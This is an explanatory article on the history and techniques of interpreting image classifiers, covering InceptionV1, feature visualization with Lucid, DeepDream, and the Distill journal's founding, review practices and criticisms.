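# Lucid, OpenAI Microscope, Captum and the Distill journal: tools for interpreting vision models and what became of them

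## Looking inside image classifiers before 2017

Interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network produces its outputs. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic whose constants, the weights, come from automatic training, so even its builders cannot tell from its code why it labels one photograph "Labrador retriever" and another "tiger cat". Between 2017 and 2021, researchers at Google, OpenAI and Facebook built shared resources for studying this in image-recognition networks. Distill, an online journal, published interactive articles on machine learning from 2017 to 2021. Lucid is a code library that draws what a chosen part of a network responds to. Olah and Satyanarayan (2018) announced it that March in a Google blog post, *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*. Captum is a library that divides a model's output among the inputs that produced it, and Facebook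 (2021) dates its release to a developer conference in October 2019. Microscope, a website that OpenAI opened in April 2020, held Lucid's drawings for every significant layer and neuron of several well-studied vision networks.

### From pixels to class scores

An image classifier takes in a picture as a grid of numbers and outputs a score for each category in its training data. Most of the research around Lucid and Distill studied one classifier, InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet. Szegedy, Liu and colleagues described it in *Going deeper with convolutions* (2014) and used it to win that year's ImageNet competition. The competition supplied about 1.2 million training photographs, each with one of 1,000 labels, including separate labels for Siberian husky and Eskimo dog. A single InceptionV1 network failed to include the right label among its five highest scores for 10.07% of photographs.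 The winning entry reduced this error to 6.67% by averaging the scores of seven such networks over 144 crops of each picture.

InceptionV1 is a convolutional network that takes images of 224 by 224 pixels, with three numbers per pixel for red, green and blue. Its first layer has 64 filters, each a set of weights covering a patch of 7 by 7 pixels. The network multiplies the numbers in the patch by the weights, adds up the products, and replaces the total with zero if it is negative. It repeats this calculation across the image, moving the filter two pixels at a time. The results form a grid of 112 by 112 values, called a channel. The values are high wherever the image contains the pattern that the filter matches, such as an edge at a certain angle.

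The first layer's 64 filters produce 64 channels, which the next layer takes as input just as the first layer took the three colours. The next layer's filters therefore match arrangements of edges, and later layers match arrangements of those. At several points a pooling step keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, which halves the width and height of the grid. The convolutional layers after the first three are grouped into what Szegedy and colleagues named Inception modules. Each module runs filters one, three and five positions wide in parallel with a pooling step, then stacks all the resulting channels. The first module outputs 64 + 128 + 32 + 32 = 256 channels.

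| Stage of InceptionV1 | Grid of positions | Channels |
|---|---|---|
| Input image | 224 × 224 | 3 |
| First convolution | 112 × 112 | 64 |
| Second group of convolutions | 56 × 56 | 192 |
| Modules 3a and 3b | 28 × 28 | 256, then 480 |
| Modules 4a to 4e | 14 × 14 | 512, rising to 832 |
| Modules 5a and 5b | 7 × 7 | 832, then 1,024 |
| Average over all positions | 1 × 1 | 1,024 |
| Class scores | none | 1,000 |

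Articles in Distill label the modules "mixed3a", "mixed4d" and so on. The number of channels grows as the grid shrinks. The last averaging step leaves 1,024 numbers that no longer correspond to positions in the image. The final layer computes 1,000 weighted sums of these numbers, one per category, and the softmax function converts the sums into probabilities that add up to one.

An activation is the value one neuron takes for a given input. Module 4d has 528 channels on a 14 by 14 grid, so a single photograph produces 103,488 activations there. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, Distill, 2018) represents such a layer as a cube in which two axes are positions in the image, the third is the channel, and each cell is one neuron's activation.

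Nobody specifies what the channels in the middle layers should detect, because the training labels cover only the final output. In *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015) displayed the 256 channels of one layer as small grey images that updated live as someone moved in front of a webcam. The network was an earlier ImageNet classifier with fewer layers than InceptionV1. One channel responded to the faces of humans, cats and lions, although ImageNet has no category for faces. Yosinski and colleagues explain this by saying that a face is useful partial information for choosing among the categories that do exist.

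Activations show what a network computed for one picture. To find out what would change the result, researchers use the gradient of a class score with respect to the image. This gradient is a list that gives, for every pixel value, how fast the score would rise if that value rose a little. If the entry for one pixel's red value is 0.02, then adding 1 to that value adds roughly 0.02 to the score. For InceptionV1 the list has 150,528 entries, and a procedure called backpropagation computes them all in one backward pass through the network. Training uses the same procedure to work out how to change the weights, which stay fixed when researchers study a finished network. Because a deep network is far from linear, the gradient describes its behaviour only for very small changes to the picture.

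### Two questions about one photograph

Olah and Satyanarayan introduced Lucid with a photograph of a puppy and a kitten. InceptionV1 gives the photograph a high score for "Labrador retriever", and a few channels in the middle of the network have high activations at the position of the puppy's ear. By themselves, these activations are close to useless, because even an expert learns nothing from being told that "Neuron 538 fired a little bit", as Olah and Satyanarayan put it.

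Feature visualization produces a picture of what that channel responds to in general. A program starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels, using the gradient of the channel's activation, until the channel responds strongly. For this channel, the picture fills with floppy ears. The puppy photograph served only to select the channel, and the picture depends on the network alone.

Attribution divides an output among the inputs or inner units that led to it. It can show, for example, which part of the photograph of a puppy and a kitten produced the score for "Labrador retriever". Attribution over pixels gives a saliency map, a heat map that for this label should ideally be bright on the puppy and dark on the kitten, and the reverse for "tiger cat". Attribution can also be applied to channels inside the network. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues use a simple estimate of each channel's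 share, its activation times the gradient. On their photograph, the floppy-ear channels raise the score for "Labrador retriever".

Feature visualization and attribution are easy to confuse. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) describes them as the two main threads of a young field and notes that some earlier papers had used the name "feature visualization" for attribution. Knowing what a network can detect doesn't show what it relied on for a particular image, since a network with an excellent ear detector may still score a photograph of a dog based on the lawn behind it. Nor does a heat map that highlights the ear show whether the network responded to the ear's shape or the fur's texture.

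### From activation maximization to DeepDream

In *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009), Erhan, Bengio and colleagues at the University of Montreal proposed a method they named activation maximization. It follows the gradient in the space of input images to find the image that most strongly activates a chosen unit. Their networks were tiny by later standards, trained on handwritten digits and on 12-pixel-wide patches of natural images. They ran the search from nine random starting images per unit and were surprised that most runs ended in roughly the same pattern. In larger networks trained on photographs, the unmodified procedure tended to produce high-frequency noise, and much of the research up to 2017 went into suppressing it.

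In 2013 two groups turned to ImageNet classifiers. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, ran a network's operations in reverse to trace an activation in a middle layer back to the pixels behind it. According to Yosinski and colleagues, the resulting pictures suggested using smaller filters, and the redesigned network led the field on ImageNet that year. At Oxford, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used the gradient of the class score with respect to the image in two ways. They repeatedly adjusted a blank image along the gradient to produce a picture of a whole category. They also computed the gradient once for a real photograph and shaded each pixel by the size of its gradient entry to make a saliency map. The paper also showed that Zeiler and Fergus's reversed network performs almost the same calculation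 as the gradient, apart from how it handles the step that sets negative values to zero.

Simonyan and colleagues also tested their maps by converting each one into a box around the presumed object and entering the boxes in ImageNet's contest for locating objects. With five guesses allowed per image, the method failed on 46.4% of the test set, against 29.9% for the winner. That is respectable for a network whose training labels never included an object's position, and it means the maps contain information about where objects are. The result is weaker evidence that the maps show what the network's score depends on, because a map could outline a dog neatly even if the score depended on something else.

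The work reached a wide public in June 2015, when three Google engineers, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, published *Inceptionism* (2015), with the images that soon became known as DeepDream. They fed a photograph to a network, picked a layer, and altered the photograph to strengthen whatever that layer had already detected. They summarized the instruction as "Whatever you see there, I want more of it!" After enough repetitions, a cloud that looked slightly like a bird became a detailed bird. Lower layers produced strokes and ornament, while higher layers produced whole animals and buildings. The engineers also used the technique to diagnose what a network had learned. When they generated images of dumbbells from noise, the dumbbells came with muscular arms, and they guessed that the training photographs had rarely or never shown a dumbbell without someone lifting it. Two weeks later they released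 the code in a second post, *DeepDream* (2015), and artists began using it.

### Separate code, frameworks and archives

Each of these groups largely wrote its own software. Simonyan and colleagues built their network with the cuda-convnet toolbox, while Yosinski and colleagues and the DeepDream engineers used Caffe. This continued in attribution research. *Software and application patterns for explanation methods* (Alber, 2019) surveyed the code that accompanied well-known methods and found one in Caffe, another in MatLab, Python and Caffe, several in TensorFlow, and one in scikit-learn. To compare the methods, researchers first had to get all of this code running on the same model. *iNNvestigate neural networks!* (Alber, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2018) calls such a comparison "a major effort" and offers a library with many methods behind one interface. The library accepted only models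 written in Keras, a package that runs on top of TensorFlow.

Caffe, TensorFlow and PyTorch are frameworks, the software in which people write and run neural networks. They provide ready-made operations such as convolution and pooling, run them on graphics processors, and compute gradients automatically. An interpretability library relies on the framework to read activations from the middle of a model and to compute gradients. Lucid's introductory tutorial starts by importing TensorFlow, Google's framework. Captum is a library for PyTorch, Facebook's framework. TensorFlow cannot compute gradients through a PyTorch model, because the model consists of PyTorch's own objects.

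Moving a library to another framework means writing a new version, called a port, which takes more than renaming operations. Engineers in *Challenges and Practices of Deep Learning Model Reengineering* (2023) report that the same operation often has different names in two frameworks, and that operations that should be identical, such as a standard training algorithm, behave differently. One of them had trouble even within TensorFlow, because early and later versions computed gradients differently and the same code gave different results. *Ivy* (2021) proposes a layer of software on top of all the frameworks so that a function written once would run in any of them; without such a layer, "drag-and-drop" exchange of code was not possible at the time. Volunteers also write ports by hand, such as Lucent, which recreates in PyTorch some of Lucid's notebooks (documents that mix text with runnable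 code).

Someone also has to keep a library working as its framework changes. Most open-source projects, including Lucid and Captum, are kept in repositories on the website GitHub. A repository holds a project's code and history, along with users' bug reports and changes proposed by outsiders. An owner who no longer maintains a project can archive its repository, which makes all of this material read-only, according to GitHub's *Archiving repositories*. Anyone can still copy the project and continue from the copy, and the owner can unarchive the original at any time. Until then, nobody can merge a fix into the original, even one that a user has already written. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists Lucid's repository as archived.

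## Distill opens as a journal for interactive articles, 2017–2020

Shan Carter and Chris Olah of the research team Google Brain opened Distill on 20 March 2017. Olah had co-written the 2015 post that made DeepDream famous. Google (Carter and Olah, 2017), the start-up investor Y Combinator (Nielsen, 2017), DeepMind (Mohamed and King, 2017) and OpenAI (Brockman and Karpathy, 2017) each announced Distill in a post that day. Carter and Olah edited the journal, and Michael Nielsen, Shakir Mohamed and Andrej Karpathy sat on its steering committee. Carter and Olah had been publishing articles informally since September 2016, including interactive pieces on handwriting generation and on t-SNE, a method for plotting complicated data in two dimensions.

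### Academic credit for explanations

Carter and Olah argued that machine learning had plenty of conferences and journals, but none for explanations and interactive diagrams. Existing venues published PDFs, which cannot hold a diagram that changes as the reader moves a slider. Without a venue, much of this work did not count as "real academic contributions", and the people who made it missed out on academic support. Some wrote an ordinary paper around an interactive piece to have something citable. The editors call these "proxy papers" on Distill's front page and complain that they create extra work.

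Distill was designed to look like a conventional journal to universities, so that they would give its articles the same credit as any other journal paper. It had peer review, a periodical serial number and a permanent identifier for each article, and Nielsen pointed out that its articles would appear in Google Scholar, which counts citations. The plan assumed that universities would give this credit and that lack of credit was the main reason people didn't write interactive articles. The editors abandoned both assumptions in *Distill Hiatus* (2021).

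The founders also set up a prize for clear explanations of machine learning, wherever they had appeared. *The Distill Prize for Clarity in Machine Learning* announced awards of about $10,000 per winner from a $125,000 endowment, funded by Olah, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jeff Dean of Google, DeepMind and the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organization. The prize was legally separate from the journal, and the organizers aimed to choose the first winners by the end of February 2018. *Distill Update 2018* reported that August that the editors had 59 submissions but had not yet given an award. They blamed the delay on their own perfectionism and on several entries that were lecture series many hours long, which they had not anticipated and had no good process for judging. They set Thanksgiving as the new target.

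### One repository per article

Each Distill article was a web page with its own GitHub repository, and its authors worked on it much as programmers work on software. According to *How to Create a Distill Article*, the simplest repository contained a single HTML file with one line that loaded a script from Distill's website. Authors typed their names, references and footnotes between simple tags, and the script turned these into a byline, a bibliography and numbered citations that showed their details when the reader hovered over them. The script also provided page layouts that let a wide figure extend beyond the text column. Authors programmed the interactive diagrams themselves. For more help, they could use Distill's starter kit, which packaged the tools that Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues had used for their article on the building blocks of interpretability. The template was free to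 reuse, and authors outside the journal did so.

To submit an article, authors gave a reviewers' account access to its repository, which could still be private. Distill's server then built the page and put it at an unlisted, password-protected address. If it had the right permissions, the server rebuilt the page whenever the authors uploaded a change. For repositories under personal accounts, it tried to rebuild the page once a day. Reviewers could therefore read a working version of the article, including its sliders.

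An editor first decided whether a submission suited the journal, which took roughly one to four weeks, and then brought in outside reviewers for another one to three months, according to estimates in *Publishing in the Distill Research Journal*. Reviewers wrote their comments as GitHub issues, which are normally used to report software bugs. On publication, the article's repository became public, along with the reviews and the history of earlier drafts. Any reader could then open an issue or propose a correction, and if the author left a serious problem unaddressed, the editors could display it in the article's margin.

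Rosenthal's *Distill: Is This What Journals Should Look Like?* (2017) examined whether such pages could be preserved as well as a PDF can. Rosenthal loaded an article, switched off the laptop's WiFi and found that the examples still worked, because the browser had already downloaded all the code. In principle, an archive could therefore store a complete working copy, although the Internet Archive's first attempt worked only in part. An article that needed a data centre to run its model could not be preserved this way. The discussions on GitHub would not automatically be preserved either, since GitHub is not an archive. Rosenthal also tried to find out who was paying for the journal and could not. Distill was free to read and apparently charged authors nothing, yet its graphics clearly took expert help.

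### Goh's article on momentum

Goh's *Why Momentum Really Works* (2017) became the editors' favourite example of what an interactive article could do. Its subject is a small change to gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks. Gradient descent calculates which change to the weights would reduce the network's error fastest, takes a small step in that direction, and repeats. With momentum, each step also includes a fraction of the previous one:

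z ← βz + gradient

w ← w − αz

Here w stands for the weights, z for the accumulated direction of movement, α for the step size and β for the momentum. Setting β to zero gives plain gradient descent. Goh accepts the usual comparison of momentum to a heavy ball rolling downhill, but finds that it leaves many important behaviours unexplained.

Goh's alternative starts from the simplest useful case, an error surface shaped like a smooth bowl. The remaining error then splits into separate components, one for each main direction of the bowl. If the curvature in a direction is λ, each step of gradient descent multiplies that component by 1 − αλ, where α is the step size. One of the article's diagrams has three components, with curvatures of 0.01, 0.1 and 1, and a slider for the step size. At a step size of 1, the component in the steepest direction disappears after one step, the middle one shrinks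 by 10% per step, and the one in the flattest direction shrinks by only 1%. A larger step size shrinks the flattest component faster, but past 2 the multiplier for the steepest direction drops below −1, so its error grows with every step and the method fails. The best setting is 2/(0.01 + 1), or about 1.98, and even then the slowest components shrink by only about 2% per step.

A later diagram adds a slider for momentum. Let κ be the largest curvature divided by the smallest, which is 100 in this example. With the best settings, plain gradient descent multiplies the error by (κ − 1)/(κ + 1), or 0.98, per step in the long run, and gradient descent with momentum multiplies it by (√κ − 1)/(√κ + 1), or 0.82. At those rates, reducing the error to a hundredth of its size takes about 230 steps without momentum and about 23 with it. With momentum, though, the diagram shows the error rippling as it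 falls.

A printed paper could include the same formulas and a few curves, but the slider lets readers find the limit at 2 themselves and see how close the best setting is to it. According to the 2018 update, building the diagram also changed Goh's understanding by revealing an unexpected effect of momentum on the different components. The editors took this as support for their view that a good explanation is a way of thinking about an idea, not just polish added afterwards. This example concerns what Goh learned, and the update does not compare how much readers learned from the sliders and from static figures.

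Goh's acknowledgements describe the work other people put into the article. Carter completely redesigned many of the interactive parts and made the page run faster, and Olah edited everything from the overall structure to the alignment of the equations. One of the two reviewers, who stayed anonymous, found two significant errors in the manuscript. After publication, one reader spotted a mistake in an equation and another corrected typos throughout the text.

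### The 2018 update

By August 2018, Distill had published 12 papers and had more than a million readers. Its papers averaged 23 citations each, which would have put it in the top 2% of journals in a standard index. The editors called this comparison somewhat unfair, since a journal that publishes very little can more easily limit itself to papers with an impact. With so few papers, one or two popular ones could also account for much of the average.

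The update's notebook numbers better indicate how deeply people engaged with the articles. Several recent articles had a link beneath a diagram to a notebook that reproduced it. Readers could open the notebook in a browser, without installing anything, and change the code to try new experiments. Over 6,000 people had opened one, about 3% of those who had viewed the articles with such links. The editors expected that making experiments this convenient would encourage people to build on published work.

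The main problem was the editors' time. They were volunteers with full-time research jobs, and they had decided at the start to teach authors the design skills that most researchers lack, which could take 20 to 80 hours per article. An editor who had spent weeks coaching an author then had to decide whether to accept the article, and this made the review slow and indecisive for some authors. Authors often spent over 100 hours on an article themselves, by the journal's estimate. Greydanus (2020), in *The Paths Perspective on Value Learning*, recalls deleting the whole draft and starting again a couple of times, and advises others to allow twice as long for writing and review as they would for a conference paper.

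In response, the editors dropped mentorship from the review policy. They would consider only complete articles and judge them as they stood, using a published worksheet of criteria. They planned to help authors in ways that did not take hours of individual attention, recruit more editors, and accept more short articles. They also hoped to expand slowly into other sciences, because too few people combined machine learning with this style of writing. They tightened the rule against publishing the same work twice, fearing that people would see a Distill article as the blog post accompanying a "real" paper.

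Editors still did some coaching under the new policy. Greydanus, whose article appeared after the change, describes editors who "spent a lot of time teaching me". Coaching was no longer an obligation, but most authors still lacked the design skills it was meant to provide.

### A journal written largely by its editors

Two months before the update, Kent Anderson, a former publisher at *Science*, had attacked the journal in The Scholarly Kitchen's *Has Google Become a Journal Publisher?* (2018). He counted 26 authors across the ten articles published by then, of whom 21 worked at Google and 12 had been editors of Distill. Anderson counted authors again for each article, so the 12 editors were really three people: Olah, counted six times; Carter, counted five times; and Arvind Satyanarayan, counted once, who became an editor two months after publishing there. Most of the ten articles had at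 least one editor as an author.

Anderson had other complaints. Carter and Olah had described Distill as independent, but Google owned its web address, and Anderson found no record of a separate legal entity. The prize was overdue, and the editors and an adviser had not answered emails. Anderson advised the editors to separate the journal from Google and add an editorial board and a management layer. Anderson also speculated that Google kept its name off Distill to avoid a publisher's legal liabilities, but gave no direct evidence.

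Stephen Downes, who writes about online learning, replied that The Scholarly Kitchen was largely an advocacy blog for publishing companies. Downes thought researchers already took Distill seriously, so it was the established journals that needed to adapt. The readership figures give this view some support, but Downes did not address the author counts, and a popular journal can still be too close to its authors.

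The August update addressed the conflict of interest without mentioning Anderson. The editors wrote that people in such a small field often know one another, and that they had been relying on the steering committee to find independent editors for difficult cases. Under the new rules, an outside researcher would serve as "acting editor" whenever an editor was an author or could not be objective, and Distill would publish that person's name with the article. The rules could not change who wrote the articles, because the people most willing to spend 100 hours on one were often the journal's founders.

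### Discussion articles and threads

In 2019 the editors tried a new format, a public debate about a paper that had appeared elsewhere. The paper, by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues at MIT, concerned adversarial examples, which are images with changes too small for people to notice that cause a network to give the wrong label. Ilyas's group altered training images so that a network assigned each one to a different category, then relabelled the images with that category. To a person, the images looked mislabelled, but a new network trained only on them learned to classify ordinary images. The group concluded that the tiny changes contain patterns that people cannot see but that help to predict the category.

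Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *A Discussion of "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features"*, collected six comments and the original authors' replies. Preetum Nakkiran and Gabriel Goh, who had both been sceptical, independently rebuilt the experiment and got the same result. Goh then tested whether the altered images contained faint traces of patterns that people can see. These traces contributed a little when the new labels were random, but Goh found no sign of them in a stricter version where a fixed rule determined the labels. Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples from which a new network learned nothing useful, which suggests that some adversarial examples are just faults in the network. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Ilyas's group replied that it had never meant to deny this and promised to clarify the point in the paper.

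Some commenters spent weeks on the work, far more time than the editors were used to from peer reviewers. Few ordinary submissions would attract that much effort. This paper was already the subject of intense debate, and the editors had picked several commenters because they were studying its results anyway.

The thread, introduced in March 2020, was a series of short articles on one subject that could grow over time. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) opened the first series, *Thread: Circuits* (2020), about the connections between neurons in image classifiers. The series page describes the thread as "an experimental format" for invited short articles and critical commentary. A second series, *Thread: Differentiable Self-organizing Systems* (2020), dealt with grids of simple cells that learn to form patterns together, and was still growing in February 2021, when *Self-Organising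 Textures* (2021) appeared. Every article had its own identifier, so authors could get credit for a piece before the whole project was finished. In 2018 the editors had worried that their standards led people to hold back early results, and threads gave people a way to publish them.

Threads also raised the journal's output. ML Anthology's *Distill 2020* lists 13 papers for that year, one more than Distill had published in total by August 2018. Eight of the 13 belong to the two threads, counting their introductory pages, and Olah is an author of six.

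## Lucid: drawing what a neuron responds to, 2017–2019

Distill's series on circuits illustrates neurons with computer-generated pictures of what activates them. The method comes from an earlier Distill article, *Feature Visualization*, which Chris Olah, Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert published in November 2017. Mordvintsev wrote the code for the experiments, and all three developed it into Lucid, which Google released in March 2018.

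### From noise to a picture

Making a picture takes four steps:

1. Start with an image of random noise.
2. Run the network on the image and compute the objective, a single number for how strongly the chosen part of the network responds.
3. Use backpropagation to find how each value in the image affects that number, and change the image slightly in the direction that raises it.
4. Go back to step 2. The pictures in the article took 2,560 rounds.

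What the picture shows depends on the objective:

| Objective | Number to increase |
|---|---|
| Neuron | One channel's activation at one position |
| Channel | One channel's activations at all positions |
| Layer (DeepDream) | The squares of all activations in a layer |
| Class logit | A category's score before the softmax function |
| Class probability | A category's share after the softmax function |

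Most of the article's pictures use the channel objective. A channel applies the same detector at every position, so copies of one pattern fill the whole picture. The layer objective squares the activations. The gradient of a squared activation is twice the activation, so optimization most strengthens whatever the layer already detects most strongly, which is how DeepDream turned a vaguely bird-like cloud into a bird.

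For whole categories, optimizing the logit, the category's score before the softmax function, gave better pictures than optimizing its probability. The usual explanation is that a probability can rise without any new evidence for the category. If the only two categories both score 2, each has a probability of 50%. Lowering the second category's score to 0 raises the first category's probability to 88%, although its own score hasn't changed. The article also mentions that the softmax function may be hard to optimize through, but a standard trick for avoiding that difficulty seemed no better than optimizing the raw probabilities.

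Optimizing a picture helps separate what a channel detects from things that merely accompany it in photographs. Searching the training set for the photographs that activate the channel most is easier, but if dogs usually stand on grass, the top photographs for a grass detector may all contain dogs. An optimized picture starts from noise, so a dog should appear in it only if adding one raised the activation. Photographs are still useful as a check, and the article shows them beside many of its optimized pictures.

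### Why the plain version draws noise

In practice, these four steps fill the image with fine, meaningless speckle that activates the channel strongly. With enough optimization, some of what the channel detects also appears, but the speckle dominates. *Feature Visualization* relates these patterns to adversarial examples.

According to the article, the origin of the speckle is not fully understood, but part of it comes from layers that skip positions. InceptionV1's first filters are 7 pixels wide and move 2 pixels at a time, so along a row, pixels alternate between falling under 3 and 4 filter positions. In two dimensions the count is 9, 12 or 16. The gradient at a pixel sums the contributions from all these positions, so it contains a fine checkerboard whatever the image shows. Pooling layers add to this pattern because they pass the gradient back only to the largest value in each neighbourhood.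 The checkerboard builds up in the picture over thousands of small steps along the gradient.

The remedy is to constrain the image. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert arranged the existing methods by how strongly they do this, from unconstrained optimization, which produces adversarial examples, to searching through real photographs, which brings misleading correlations. They sorted the methods in between into three families of regularization, meaning constraints that push the image towards something more natural.

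**Frequency penalization** discourages fine detail directly. The program can subtract a penalty for differences between neighbouring pixels, or blur the image a little at every step. Both methods also weaken real edges, because edges are also fine detail. Using a blur that preserves strong edges reduces this problem slightly.

**Transformation robustness** means shifting, rotating or resizing the image at random before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes can build up. For example, shifting one-pixel-wide stripes by a single pixel swaps light and dark, so an adjustment that strengthens them in one step weakens them in another. The same shift barely changes stripes 30 pixels wide. For the article's pictures, the program shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, resized it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and then shifted it again by up to 8 pixels.

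These transformations lower the score. In Lucid's tutorial, one channel reaches 2,420 without them, 1,853 with shifts of up to two pixels, and 1,196 with a full set of shifts, rotations and changes of size. Without them, the optimizer can raise the score with patterns that would vanish if the image moved slightly, so the score is a poor guide to which picture is most informative.

**Learned priors** use a second network that has learned what photographs look like. One version searches only among images that an image-generating network can produce. These pictures are the most realistic, but it is hard to tell whether a given part comes from the classifier or the generator. A generator trained on photographs of dogs might add a body to an ear even if the channel responds only to the ear. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert therefore avoided learned priors and combined random transformations with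 a different way of storing the image.

### Storing the image as waves

Every image is a sum of waves of light and dark. A wave's frequency is the number of cycles it goes through across the image. The Fourier transform converts pixel values into a coefficient for each wave, which gives its strength, and the inverse transform converts the coefficients back into pixels. In photographs, the size of the coefficients is roughly proportional to 1/f, where f is the frequency.

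Lucid builds this fact into the way it stores an image. For each wave of frequency f it keeps a number p, and it calculates the coefficient c as

c = p/f

The optimizer changes p. Let g be the gradient of the objective with respect to c, and η the step size. Since a change in p has only 1/f of its effect on c, the gradient with respect to p is g/f. One step of plain gradient ascent gives

change in p = η × g/f

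change in c = (change in p)/f = η × g/f²

The division by f therefore applies twice. If g is the same at frequencies 1 and 16, the coefficient at 16 moves 1/256 as far as the one at 1.

Lucid normally uses Adam, an optimizer that divides each number's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's usual size. This cancels the first division by f, because a gradient that is always 16 times smaller is divided by an estimate that is also 16 times smaller. Each p then moves by about η per step and each c by about η/f, so the coefficient at frequency 16 moves about one-sixteenth as far as the one at frequency 1.

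| Frequency | Relative change in c, plain gradient ascent | Relative change in c, Adam |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1/16 | about 1/4 |
| 16 | 1/256 | about 1/16 |
| 64 | 1/4,096 | about 1/64 |

In an image 128 pixels wide, frequency 64 means stripes one pixel wide, so the finest speckle grows slowest. Fine detail can still appear if the gradient keeps adding it over many steps, which is how the pictures keep their sharp edges. A blur would remove that detail at every step.

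With plain gradient ascent, optimizing Fourier coefficients instead of pixels changes the image's path only because of the division by f. The Fourier transform by itself just rotates the space of possible images, so without that scaling the image would follow the same path as it does with pixels, apart from an overall change in step size.

Dividing by frequency also changes the starting noise. ryanholbrook's *Optimization Visualization* (2021), a short program adapted partly from Lucid's code, draws a random value for each frequency from the same distribution and then divides it by that frequency, so the first image is mostly soft blotches instead of the static of random pixels.

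Colours need a similar correction, because red, green and blue tend to rise and fall together in photographs. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert measured these correlations in the training set and stored three independent mixtures of the colours instead. In the matrix in ryanholbrook's program, raising the first mixture adds 0.26 to red and 0.27 to both green and blue, which makes the image lighter. The second adds 0.09 to red and takes 0.09 from blue. The third takes 0.05 from green and adds a little to the other two. Equal steps therefore change brightness about three times as much as the balance between red and blue. A final function squeezes every value into the range a screen can display.

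These changes to the gradient are a form of preconditioning, which alters the direction and speed of the search without changing the objective. In the tutorial, another channel reaches a score of 809 after 512 steps when the image is stored as pixels, and 1,191 when it is stored as waves with separated colours. Both runs use the same random transformations, so here the higher score does suggest a more efficient search, though only for one channel.

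*Feature Visualization* leaves open whether preconditioning only speeds up the search or also changes the picture it eventually reaches. Ordinary gradient ascent still improves when given exponentially more steps, so it may simply be slow. But preconditioning reduces fine patterns even when every other form of regularization is off. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* (2018), a Distill article about other ways of storing images, offers a reason why the results might differ permanently. An objective usually has many local peaks, and the way an image is stored changes how many starting points lead to each one.

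The benefit may be mainly for human viewers. *Inverting the Feature Visualization Process for Feedforward Neural Networks* (2020) worked backwards from finished pictures to the objectives that produced them. The pictures looked notably different depending on whether the program stored pixels, plain waves or scaled waves, but the method recovered the objectives equally well from all three.

The scaling isn't enough on newer networks. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) applied Lucid's approach to a vision transformer, a later type of classifier, and found that the resulting images had far more energy in the high frequencies than natural images do. It instead fixes the strength of every wave at a value typical of natural images and lets the optimizer change only the phase, meaning where each wave's light and dark bands fall. *Representation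 Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) still uses the original idea of optimizing images as waves to reduce noise.

### Several pictures of one unit

A clean picture can still mislead by showing only one of the things a unit responds to. *Diverse feature visualizations* (Cadena, 2018) illustrates this with two kinds of cell in the brain's visual cortex. A simple cell responds to stripes at a certain angle and position, while a complex cell responds to stripes at that angle wherever the light and dark bands fall. Either cell responds most strongly to a patch of stripes, so a reader cannot tell them apart from one image.

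Earlier researchers had started the optimization from a varied set of photographs, or had sorted a unit's activations into clusters and drawn each cluster. *Feature Visualization* optimizes several pictures together and adds a term to the objective that rewards them for being different. The term borrows a measure of texture from style transfer, the technique of repainting a photograph in the manner of a given artwork. For each picture, the program calculates a Gram matrix G, whose entry for channels i and j is

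G(i, j) = Σ over positions (x, y) of activation(x, y, i) × activation(x, y, j)

An entry is large if the two channels are active in the same places. Because the sum runs over all positions, the matrix records which patterns occur together but not where. Two pictures with the same fur in different arrangements have almost the same matrix, so the objective does not reward rearranging the fur.

The program then writes out each matrix as one long list of numbers and compares every pair of pictures, a and b:

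diversity = −Σ over pairs a ≠ b of (Gₐ · G_b) / (‖Gₐ‖ ‖G_b‖)

The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is 1 if they have the same proportions and 0 if they have nothing in common. The formula counts each pair in both orders, so four identical pictures score −12 and four with no shared texture score 0. A Lucid notebook draws four pictures of a channel in module 5a this way, with a weight of 100 on the similarity penalty. The pictures show several kinds of ball, which reveals more about the channel than a single picture would.

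Viewers can use the extra pictures to correct a wrong guess about what a unit detects. Unit 143 in module 4a seems to detect fur, but its ordinary picture contains eyes and downward curves, so a viewer might conclude that it detects the tops of dogs' heads. Some of the diverse pictures have no eyes, and one has upward curves, which leaves fur as the apparent common element. The photographs that activate the unit support this reading, and one shows a spoon whose colour and texture resemble dog fur.

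Pushing the pictures to differ from one another can add irrelevant details, such as stray eyes, and doesn't necessarily separate the categories a person would choose. For example, footballs, golf balls and tennis balls remain partly mixed together in the pictures of balls.

### Units that respond to unrelated things

With the diversity term switched on, optimizing for unit 55 in module 4e produced images of cats, foxes and cars. Photographs confirmed that the unit responds to two types of animal face and to car bodies. Some combinations are easier to understand. The article's appendix has pictures for every channel from module 3a to 5b. One unit there responds to both satellite dishes and sombreros, which have a similar shape, and another responds to turtle shells and fretted instruments. By module 5b, most pictures are "nonsensical collages", and the units no longer seem to match any particular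 idea.

Researchers now call units that respond to unrelated concepts polysemantic. Such units were known before 2017, and *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists a 2016 paper by Nguyen and colleagues among earlier reports of them in vision models. They are a problem for any method that explains a network neuron by neuron, because activity in unit 55 could mean that the photograph contains a cat or a car.

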